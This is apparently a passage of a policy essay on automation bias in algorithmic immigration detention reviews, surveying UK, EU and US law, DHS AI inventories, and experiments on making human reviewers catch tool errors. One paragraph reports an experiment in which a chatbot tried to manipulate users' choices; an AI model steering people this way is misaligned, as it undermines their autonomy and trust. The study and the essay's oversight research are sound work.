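Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU and has since replaced it. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling produced the result. The words "in the taking of" suggest that a later appeal cannot make up for a lack of human review when the decision was made.

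*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's local government technology office (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, describes two roles for human review in data protection law. Human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and organisations must also carry it out to comply with the law. LOTI says the review must be more than a token gesture and should be timely, meaningful and competent.

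An agency that fails the test faces milder consequences than it would under the EU rule. The Act allows solely automated decisions in more circumstances, provided that the agency offers safeguards. *Data protection and privacy*, the relevant part of the Act, requires the agency to inform people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. If the officer with 97 acceptances was not meaningfully involved, the detainee would gain these rights but would not necessarily go free.

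Stricter limits apply to decisions that use special categories of data, such as health information. IPIC and EMRT both took in information about vulnerability, which can include health, so these limits could affect the Home Office.

The new test appears to be in force. A guide for businesses in Northern Ireland, also called *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, reports that most of the key data protection provisions had taken effect by February 2026, and lists complaints handling and some final changes to the ICO as the exceptions.

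It is less settled what counts as "meaningful" human involvement. The ICO planned to publish updated guidance on automated decisions in spring 2026, according to the law firm Kennedys in *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*. Ministers can also define by regulation when human involvement is or is not meaningful. They could declare that a caseworker who accepts an IPIC recommendation is meaningfully involved, which would weaken part of Privacy International's complaint against the Home Office.

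### Automation bias in judicial review

British officials must also follow public law, the rules courts apply when they review how public bodies use their powers. It covers every official decision, with or without software. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) argues that several of these rules could apply to automation bias, although courts had not yet used them this way.

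The closest fit is the rule against fettering discretion. An official with a power to choose must actually choose, and may not treat a policy or someone else's opinion as binding. Kazim and Tomlinson cite *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), in which the housing minister had refused permission to dig gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because he had in effect let the agriculture minister decide. By the same reasoning, an officer who follows every recommendation without thinking has let the software decide.

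Other rules concern what the officer knew and considered:

| Public-law rule | How a detained person might use it |
|---|---|
| Officials must take relevant considerations into account | The officer relied on a high flight-risk score and ignored a sick child at home |
| Officials must make reasonable inquiries | The officer did not open the file, which showed that the conviction belonged to someone else |
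| Officials must not rely on irrelevant considerations or certain mistakes of fact | The officer used a score designed to set the level of security in custody to decide whether to detain |

In some cases, a claimant would not have to mention automation bias. Suppose a lawyer sends the Home Office a medical report and the written reasons for detention do not address it. A court can find that the officer failed to consider the report without deciding whether the cause was software, tiredness or hostility.

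Kazim and Tomlinson expect more difficulty when a claim depends on automation bias itself. In their example, a triage tool flags cases as high risk and every flagged person receives an adverse decision. The court would have to work out whether officials relied on the flag or independently agreed with it. Officials will rarely admit to relying on it. The best evidence would be records of many decisions, but the government may not collect them in enough detail or publish them.

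A court could not presume bias either. Kazim and Tomlinson acknowledge that the Dutch experiments found no extra deference to algorithms. They identify conditions that make the bias more likely, including trust in the tool, output that is hard to verify, and too much or too little work. A claimant could offer evidence of these conditions alongside the acceptance rate. If officers who read similar files without seeing a recommendation detained 75 people in every 100, the gap between 75 and 97 would suggest that the tool influenced decisions. It would not show which of the 97 people the officer should have released.

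A successful public-law claim matters more in detention than in many other fields. In *Lumba* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that a public-law error that bears on the decision to detain makes the detention itself unlawful, even if the Home Office could have lawfully detained the person anyway, though the person may then receive only nominal damages.

### Due process in the United States

The Fifth Amendment forbids the US government from depriving any person of liberty without due process, and it protects non-citizens inside the country. To decide what process is due, courts often use the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh the person's interest, the government's interest, and the risk of error along with the likely value of further safeguards. The risk of error would count against a two-minute review of an unvalidated score.

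The Constitution does not always require an individual decision about risk. In *Demore v. Kim* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld mandatory detention without such a decision for certain people with criminal convictions during their removal proceedings. Where detention is discretionary, the detained person can also argue that the statute requires an individual assessment, as the plaintiffs did in *Velesaca v. Decker*.

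An older line of cases concerns whether the official who signs a decision has really considered it. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), which was about livestock market charges, the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the official must consider the evidence. When the dispute returned in 1941, the court disapproved of questioning the official about how he had reached his decision. An ICE supervisor's review is much less formal than the hearing in *Morgan*, but if courts are similarly reluctant to allow questioning, it could be hard to find out what the supervisor did in those two minutes.

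### "A principal basis" in federal AI policy

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets separate rules for federal agencies in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025). A tool is "high-impact" if its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on matters such as civil liberties. Uses presumed to be high-impact include risk assessments of individuals in law enforcement and assessments of foreign nationals seeking access to the country, including for detention.

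The memo requires agencies to test high-impact tools before use, assess and monitor their effects, train the operators and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, affected people must have access to a timely human review and an appeal. An agency must stop using a tool that does not meet these requirements unless its chief AI officer waives them. The memo creates no rights for the public, so a detainee could not win release just by showing that ICE had violated it.

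OMB states that a tool can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". An agency therefore cannot avoid that label just by having a person review the tool's output. It can still argue that the decision was based on the reviewer's own work rather than on the output.

The memo excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", which seems to exempt the RCA. Even a very simple model would count as AI if it learned its weights from data.

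### The dispute over Homeland Security's inventory

Agencies must publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 205 active uses in the DHS inventory of January 2026. DHS classed 51 as high-impact and 108 as not high-impact. It placed the other 46 in a third category, for uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact but DHS decided were not.

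For most of the 46, DHS argued that the AI supported a decision without being its principal basis. One example is ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps ICE's deportation officers extract information from records such as warrants. DHS wrote that ELITE's outputs "are limited to normalized address data". An officer who uses an address to look for someone must still decide whether to arrest them, so this argument is stronger than just claiming that a person checks the output. DHS had relied more directly on human review under the Biden administration's policy, according to the online law journal Just Security.

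Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues that people cannot judge independently of an output they have already seen. She makes a stronger argument about autonomous border surveillance towers, which DHS does not class as high-impact because the AI "merely alerts" agents to the presence of an item. Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go. An agent can reject a false alert but cannot review a person or vehicle that the tower failed to flag. The same argument applies to ELITE if the addresses it provides determine which homes officers visit.

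Froude goes too far in claiming that DHS has declined to class its immigration enforcement tools as high-impact. The January inventory lists Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app that ICE agents use, as high-impact. But ICE was already using the app without two of the safeguards that go with that label, a finished impact assessment and an appeal process.

DHS updated the inventory in July, three months after OMB's deadline for putting the safeguards in place. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported that the department had generally filled in the missing risk information for high-impact tools. But Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers without explaining why, and deleted the risk information it had previously published. Tom Bowman of the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology objected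 that the department gave the least explanation for the decisions that needed it most.

The update also recorded that ICE had retired the Hurricane Score, a high-impact tool it had used since 2019. The tool rated, from one to five, how likely people under supervision outside detention were to abscond. Mackler (2026) explains in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* that one of its inputs was the person's current level of monitoring. Closer monitoring could therefore raise a person's score, and the higher score could be used to justify even closer monitoring.

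The inventories may also be incomplete. Mackler cites internal records showing that ICE had about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal employment, has since interpreted "principal basis" in more detail in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (August 2026). In OPM's view, AI is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently examines the underlying records and justifies the decision from them. AI is a principal basis if officials simply ratify its output, "notwithstanding the nominal review step", or if the reasons for rejecting a candidate merely restate the AI's.

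OPM consulted OMB, but OPM's guidance covers hiring and does not bind DHS. It still shows what evidence could support the department's position. DHS would need records of officers' independent reasoning, which a short inventory description does not provide.

### Testing the 97 acceptances

Suppose now that the officer's tool learned its scoring from past cases, so that the AI rules apply. Each file takes 15 minutes to read, and the officer's written reasons repeat the tool's. The likely results would be:

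| Rule | Does the officer's involvement count? | Effect for the agency or the detainee |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not | The decision is unlawful unless an exception applies |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | The tool is high-risk either way | The authority must show that it enabled proper oversight |
| UK data protection law | Probably not | The detainee gains the safeguards, and stricter limits may apply to health data |
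| UK public law | Doubtful, especially where the officer missed something important in the file | A court can find the detention unlawful |
| US due process | Uncertain, because courts are reluctant to examine an official's reasoning | A challenge is stronger where the law requires an individual decision |
| M-25-21 | Probably not, on OPM's reading | The tool is high-impact, but the detainee cannot enforce the memo |

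If the tool ran on fixed rules like the RCA, the AI Act and M-25-21 would probably not apply at all.

The three rejections help the agency only a little, because they show that the officer could say no, but not that the officer considered the other 97 cases. In the SCHUFA case, too, the bank followed poor scores in "almost all" cases, not every one.

Different facts could reverse several of these results. If the officer had interviewed all 100 people and read their files the day before, two minutes might be enough to compare the recommendation with the conclusion they had already reached. The acceptance rate would still be 97 percent, but the reasons would come from the officer's own work.

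A lawful review can still be poor. An officer who read every file for 20 minutes and wrote original reasons, but accepted 15 wrong recommendations, would pass most of these tests. A colleague who skimmed the files and accepted only correct recommendations could fail them. M-25-21 comes closest to addressing this problem because it requires agencies to assess how well staff interpret and act on high-impact AI, but it does not require them to measure how many wrong outputs staff catch.

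## What active and informed review would require

An official can satisfy every legal test and still miss most of a tool's errors. Catching them requires a review that is active and informed. A review is active if the official works out what should happen to the person, instead of only asking whether the recommendation looks acceptable. It is informed if the official knows the facts of the case, what the tool leaves out and how often it has been wrong.

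Supervisors would need complete information about a detainee and would have to read it before agreeing with a recommendation. Careful thought alone would not have corrected Mr VA's rating while his acquittal was missing from the tool.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual remedies, including an independent judgement before the recommendation appears, written reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing with it, a manageable workload, and audits of a sample of cases where the reviewer agreed. Researchers have tested some of these on doctors and online volunteers, with mixed results. None of the trials described below took place in a detention office.

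### Authority and time

Officials need the power to reject a recommendation without being punished if a reasonable decision turns out badly. An agency could judge each override on the evidence the official had at the time, even if the released person later disappeared.

Researchers have mostly studied rewards for being right rather than protection from blame. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people an AI assistant that was sometimes faulty. According to Shimabukuro (2026), financial incentives raised the share of faulty answers that people overrode from 20.0 to 42.3 percent. Even with incentives and feedback, people were 44 percentage points less accurate when the AI was faulty than when it was right. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found that a bonus for good performance had no consistent effect on 2,784 people who checked an AI's suggestions.

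ICE could not easily reward officers for accuracy, because it does not know which of the people it detains would have absconded if released. Protecting officers from blame for overrides would also protect those who reject sound recommendations to release. Managers would therefore have to read a sample of overrides, including both those that led to detention and those that led to release.

Time is easier to provide. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people anchored more strongly on an AI's advice when they had less time to decide. Spending ten more minutes on each of the 244,376 people ICE detained in fiscal year 2023 would take about 41,000 hours. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is the work of about 23 full-time officers. The branch has more than 8,600 employees, according to HSToday. If the officer and the supervisor each took ten more minutes, ICE would need about 45 full-time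 staff.

Evans and Koulish put the cost of detention at $208 per person per night. If an officer costs $150,000 a year (an assumed figure), 23 officers would cost about as much as 16,600 nights in custody. The extra review time would pay for itself if it saved one night of detention for every 15 people reviewed, as long as ICE did not fill the freed beds with other detainees.

But people can have enough time and still accept bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which physicians had 75 minutes for six cases, and those who received flawed advice still did worse than those who did not.

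### The file and the person

People defer to an AI more readily when its output is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. A detention office could therefore link each entry that raises a score to its source document. A supervisor who sees 7 points for a drink-driving charge could then open the police report from the same screen.

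Linking records from thousands of courts and police forces would be expensive, and some documents would always be missing, so the agency would need a rule for those cases. It could leave the points out until someone finds the document, which would sometimes underrate a dangerous person, or keep them in, which would leave some people detained because of a clerical error.

The detainee can also point out mistakes that appear in every database. Before the supervisor decides, an officer could read out the entries that raised the score and ask the detainee whether they are right. Someone whose file lists another man's robbery conviction could say so, and the officer could compare fingerprints or dates of birth.

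Some people will lie, and an officer may struggle to verify a claim about a sick relative or a stable home. Many people will also need an interpreter for the interview, and the officer will need a private room to ask about torture or abuse. Ten extra minutes would often be too short for such an interview.

### A judgement before the score

Cognitive forcing functions are steps that interrupt quick, intuitive decisions and make people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. A detention officer could record a decision and the main reason for it before the software shows its score. If the officer then changed the decision, both versions would stay on file.

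Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether it matters if people see an AI assessment before or after making their own judgement. In their experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and judged whether each defendant was guilty. A supposed AI system gave an assessment that matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Seventy-six participants saw the assessment before judging, and the other 74 judged first. Across this and a second experiment, wrong advice reduced accuracy, particularly among people who saw it before judging.

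Part of that difference is inevitable, because advice cannot affect a judgement that someone has already recorded. The detainee benefits only if the official keeps to a sound judgement after seeing the score.

Agudo and colleagues modelled the task on RisCanvi, a tool that rates prisoners' risk in Catalonia. Officials there see its rating first and disagree with it 3.2 percent of the time, although only about two in ten of the prisoners it rates high risk go on to reoffend.

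Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several forcing measures in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). As Agudo and colleagues describe it, participants looked for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered before seeing the AI's wrong advice did better and followed it less, though they still sometimes did. According to Communications of the ACM, participants disliked the measures, and those more inclined to reason things through benefited most. Officers who already think carefully may therefore gain more from such measures than those who most need help.

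An officer who makes an early judgement could also come to feel bound to defend it. In an experiment on overseeing AI, reviewers could record, before seeing the AI's answer, that they leaned towards neither answer (*Confirmation bias*, 2025). A detention form could include the same option.

Asking officials to decide before they see the RCA's recommendation reduces anchoring but does little about their own leanings. Supervisors in New York detained nearly everyone in 2018 even when the RCA made no recommendation, so this measure would probably have changed few outcomes there.

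Another option is to stop the software from recommending an action. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 other people, who chose between medical and police help in mental health crises. Without AI advice, their choices showed no bias. When a biased system recommended an action, they chose police help more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same kind of system only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased. An RCA redesigned this way could flag a missed court date without recommending detention.

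### Reasons for accepting and rejecting

IPIC prompts caseworkers to explain rejections but not acceptances. An experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests that this kind of imbalance affects people's decisions. Participants checked carbon dioxide emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some only had to mark a wrong figure, while others also had to supply the right one. The extra work made people more likely to accept wrong figures.

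An agency can remove the imbalance by requiring a reason for every decision or by requiring none. Requiring none adds no work but leaves auditors with little to read. If a written reason takes three minutes, writing one for each of the 244,376 detentions would take about 12,200 hours, or a year's work for roughly seven full-time officers.

Requiring people to write something may not make them think harder. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment in which 150 people made choices, such as which hotel to book, with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them. Without protection, they followed the chatbot's steering 71.7 percent of the time. A warning that appeared at the right moment reduced this to 53.7 percent. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the figure was 63.0 percent, which was not statistically significantly lower than with no protection. The difference between the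 two warning groups was not significant either, so the experiment does not prove that writing made the warning less effective.

*AI Watchdog* also cites a 2026 study by Shrika Vejandla and colleagues in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce the effect of a biased AI on decisions about mental health emergencies. *Who Does What*, a study of the roles people give to language models, warns that forcing measures can worsen automation bias and mentions physicians who tire of constant alerts.

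Officers who process dozens of people a day could start pasting the same written reason into every file. Requiring them to cite a fact from the file that is not on the score screen would discourage this. An officer could then write "missed two hearings in 2024 after receiving notice" but not "high flight risk." A manager could check a sample of these facts against the records.

### Training, warnings and explanations

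Bad advice can still mislead people who have had general training. In the trial of physicians trained in AI, those who received flawed advice in three of the six cases scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received sound advice scored 84.9 percent. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the training helped.

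Training officers on a tool's known errors might work better than general advice to be careful. ICE could show officers real files in which the RCA wrongly treated a domestic violence charge as requiring detention, and ask them to find the mistake. ICE would have to record errors as it discovers them to keep the training up to date.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, had a better result. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Some physicians also saw a "nudge" that stated how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and marked each recommendation with a traffic light based on the average rating from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations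 (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9 points).

The trial does not show whether the accuracy statement or the traffic light helped. ICE could not copy the accuracy statement, because there is no known accuracy figure for the RCA's ratings. It could build a simple traffic light that turned amber when, for example, the file contained no court record for a conviction. But a green light could make officers less careful about errors it fails to flag.

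Explanations have a weaker record, as *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also concludes. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, Sander de Jong and colleagues gave people only part of an explanation, so that they had to work out the rest. They tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions, though *AI Watchdog* describes the effect as smaller than that of full explanations.

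The choice of reviewer may matter as much as the training. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic factors such as age and sex, and people sceptical of AI caught more errors. An agency could assign some sceptics to each team. It would still have to check their overrides, because an officer may distrust the RCA for recommending too many releases.

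### Disclosure and published rules

Most proposals for better oversight focus on the official. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that the central question is whether the person being judged can understand, question and reshape the decision. In detention there is also a practical reason to involve that person, as Serco lowered Mr VA's ratings the day after he complained about an entry he had found through a freedom of information request.

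Disclosure would mean giving the detainee the facts used, the points assigned to each, the resulting rating and the officer's reasons, in a language they understand. Agencies worry that people will learn to manipulate the tool, and the Australian department made this argument when it withheld the SRAT's weightings. The concern is fair for answers that officers cannot verify, such as drug use, but a detainee cannot change an old conviction or the date of a removal order by learning how many points it carries.

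Disclosure to the judge is harder to get right, because a judge who sees the rating may anchor on it. The court could receive the facts and documents first, and the rating only if one side disputes how ICE used it. The detainee's lawyer could then expose a false entry without the judge first seeing the label "high flight risk".

Agencies should also publish changes to the rules before they take effect, with the date and reason for each, so that officers know when the meaning of a rating has changed. An agency could first run the new rules on a year of old cases and report how many recommendations would differ. If ICE had done this before June 2017, Congress and the public would have seen that recommendations to release would fall to zero.

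Researchers have not tested public notice the way they have tested warnings and forcing functions, so the case for it rests on this history. The main drawbacks are delay and the chance of a lawsuit before the change takes effect. An agency could also publish a rule and keep it even if everyone objects.

### Testing reviewers with known errors

These measures are of little use unless they help reviewers catch more errors, which an agency can test by planting some. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues planted errors in a study of 27 radiologists. The radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct,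 but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the rate fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

An immigration agency could adapt the method as follows:

1. Independent experts prepare files in which the right answer is clear, such as one that contains another person's conviction or omits a sole carer's child.
2. Some files contain a wrong recommendation to detain and others a wrong recommendation to release. A further set contains correct recommendations.
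3. The files enter the reviewers' normal queue without a label, and the system stops any decision on them from taking effect.
4. The agency counts how many wrong recommendations the reviewers reject and how many correct ones they reject by mistake.

The number of planted errors determines how precise the result is. If reviewers catch a share *p* of *n* errors, the approximate 95 percent margin is:

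Margin = 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]

If reviewers catch 60 percent of 50 errors, the margin of error is about 14 points, so the true catch rate could plausibly be from 46 to 74 percent. With 200 errors, the margin falls to about 7 points.

The formula assumes each decision is independent, but one careless reviewer may miss many errors. If each reviewer handles *m* of the planted cases and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same reviewer, the margin grows by a factor of √[1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]. The last column of the table assumes ten reviewers and a *ρ* of 0.05.

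| Planted errors | Margin if decisions are independent | Margin with ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 points | 15 points |
| 100 | 10 points | 12 points |
| 200 | 7 points | 9 points |
| 500 | 4 points | 8 points |

After 200 cases, adding more reviewers would improve the estimate more than giving the same ten people more files.

Planted errors should also be rare. Dratsch and colleagues used wrong suggestions in 30 percent of the later mammograms, and officers who saw mistakes that often would soon become suspicious. At a rate of 2 percent, 200 planted errors would be spread over 10,000 reviews. At its 2023 volume, ICE makes 10,000 detentions nationwide in about 15 days. Reviewing the 200 files at 20 minutes each would take only 67 hours, not counting the time needed to prepare them or to review the files with correct recommendations.

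The catch rate can mislead if the agency looks at it alone, because a reviewer can raise it by rejecting more recommendations of every kind. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell right from wrong advice from the readiness to reject advice. It measures the ability as:

*d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(wrongful-override rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of errors and wrongly rejects 10 percent of correct recommendations has a *d*′ of about 1.5. So does one who catches 80 percent and wrongly rejects 25 percent. The second reviewer overrides more often but is no better at telling which recommendations are wrong.

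*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) used this method to compare software that recommends an answer with software that helps people weigh hypotheses. People performed equally well with both over 20 decisions, but those who received recommendations needed less evidence to say yes. An agency that compared only accuracy would have missed this difference.

Planted errors mainly test whether reviewers notice false facts, missing facts and misapplied rules. They cannot show whether a real person rated a high flight risk would have come to court. The agency has to track whether people come to court after release to find that out.

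### Better review, or something else

Reformers disagree about whether improving review is the right aim. Supporters can point out that people make mistakes with or without software, and that some errors are visible only to someone who reads the file or talks to the detainee. The known remedies are fairly inexpensive, and the second trial with physicians shows that a well-designed interface can help. The case for improving review would be stronger if tests with planted errors showed that reviewers catch more of them after the changes and that good overrides outnumber bad ones. It would be weaker if most errors came from the scoring rules, which caseworkers cannot change.

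Green proposes that agencies justify a tool in two stages before using it. First, the agency must explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and provide evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions and that the planned oversight works. If the tool violates fundamental rights, suits the decision badly or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even with a human reviewer. Second, the agency must publish its justification, and cannot use the tool until the public has reviewed and approved it.

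Under this rule, ICE could not have introduced the RCA nationwide on the promise that supervisors would correct it. Detained people would no longer bear the risk of an untested system while researchers spent years obtaining its rules. The proposal is strongest where an agency has no validation study and its officers do at least as well without the tool.

Simulations can give an agency some evidence of how reviewers will behave before they use the tool. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of breast imaging, used made-up cases to test how doctors respond to AI estimates, and recommends such tests before real use. An agency could also run a small pilot, but this may understate how much reviewers will rely on the tool. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who becomes more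 responsive to a risk tool as more of her cases come with a recommendation. If ICE officers behave the same way, a trial covering one case in five would not predict how they will respond to the tool when it covers every case.

The second stage has a weakness specific to immigration. Most of the people a detention tool affects cannot vote, and a public that wants more detention might approve a harsh tool. Green's first stage would still block the tool if it violated fundamental rights, but someone independent of the agency would have to decide whether it did.

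Others want officials to follow the tool more closely and document each departure from it. Officials are inconsistent and biased too. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, collects experiments in which judges and jurors showed anchoring, confirmation bias and bias against outsiders, though by its own account this research is far from a direct estimate of how often people predict wrongly. Green himself cites evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. When a tool performs better than its reviewers, a casual override is likely to make the decision worse.

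The effect of following the RCA more closely depends heavily on who writes its rules. In New York, strict adherence would have at least doubled the number of releases in 2017, but in 2018 it would have meant detaining everyone for whom the RCA made a recommendation. Closer adherence makes sense only if an independent validation study shows that the ratings predict better than officers do for each major group of detainees, and if the agency must repeat the study whenever it rewrites the rules.

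Evans and Koulish provide the strongest case for ending the RCA. They argue that it put "a veneer of risk" on what was punishment. In their view, civil detention is constitutional only if it restricts people who are dangerous or likely to abscond. ICE instead tied the scores to its enforcement priorities, so the tool produced unconstitutional recommendations for hundreds of thousands of people. A more attentive supervisor would not fix that, because the score would still measure the wrong thing. The case for abolition is strongest if an agency keeps changing the rules to match the detentions it already wants.

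Ending the use of the tool might not by itself free many people, because officers who lean towards detention would still make the decisions. A more radical answer is to end most immigration detention. Evans and Koulish put the cost of detention at more than $3 billion a year and cite an NBC count of 24 deaths in ICE custody during the first Trump administration up to June 2019.

Governments argue that some people will disappear or hurt someone if released. How much detention they can justify depends partly on how many would do so. ICE could estimate that number by tracking what happens to the people it releases and by releasing a random share of people with borderline cases, with reminders and help to attend court. If nearly all of them came to their hearings and committed no violent crimes, detaining similar people would be hard to defend, however carefully a supervisor had reviewed each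 file.
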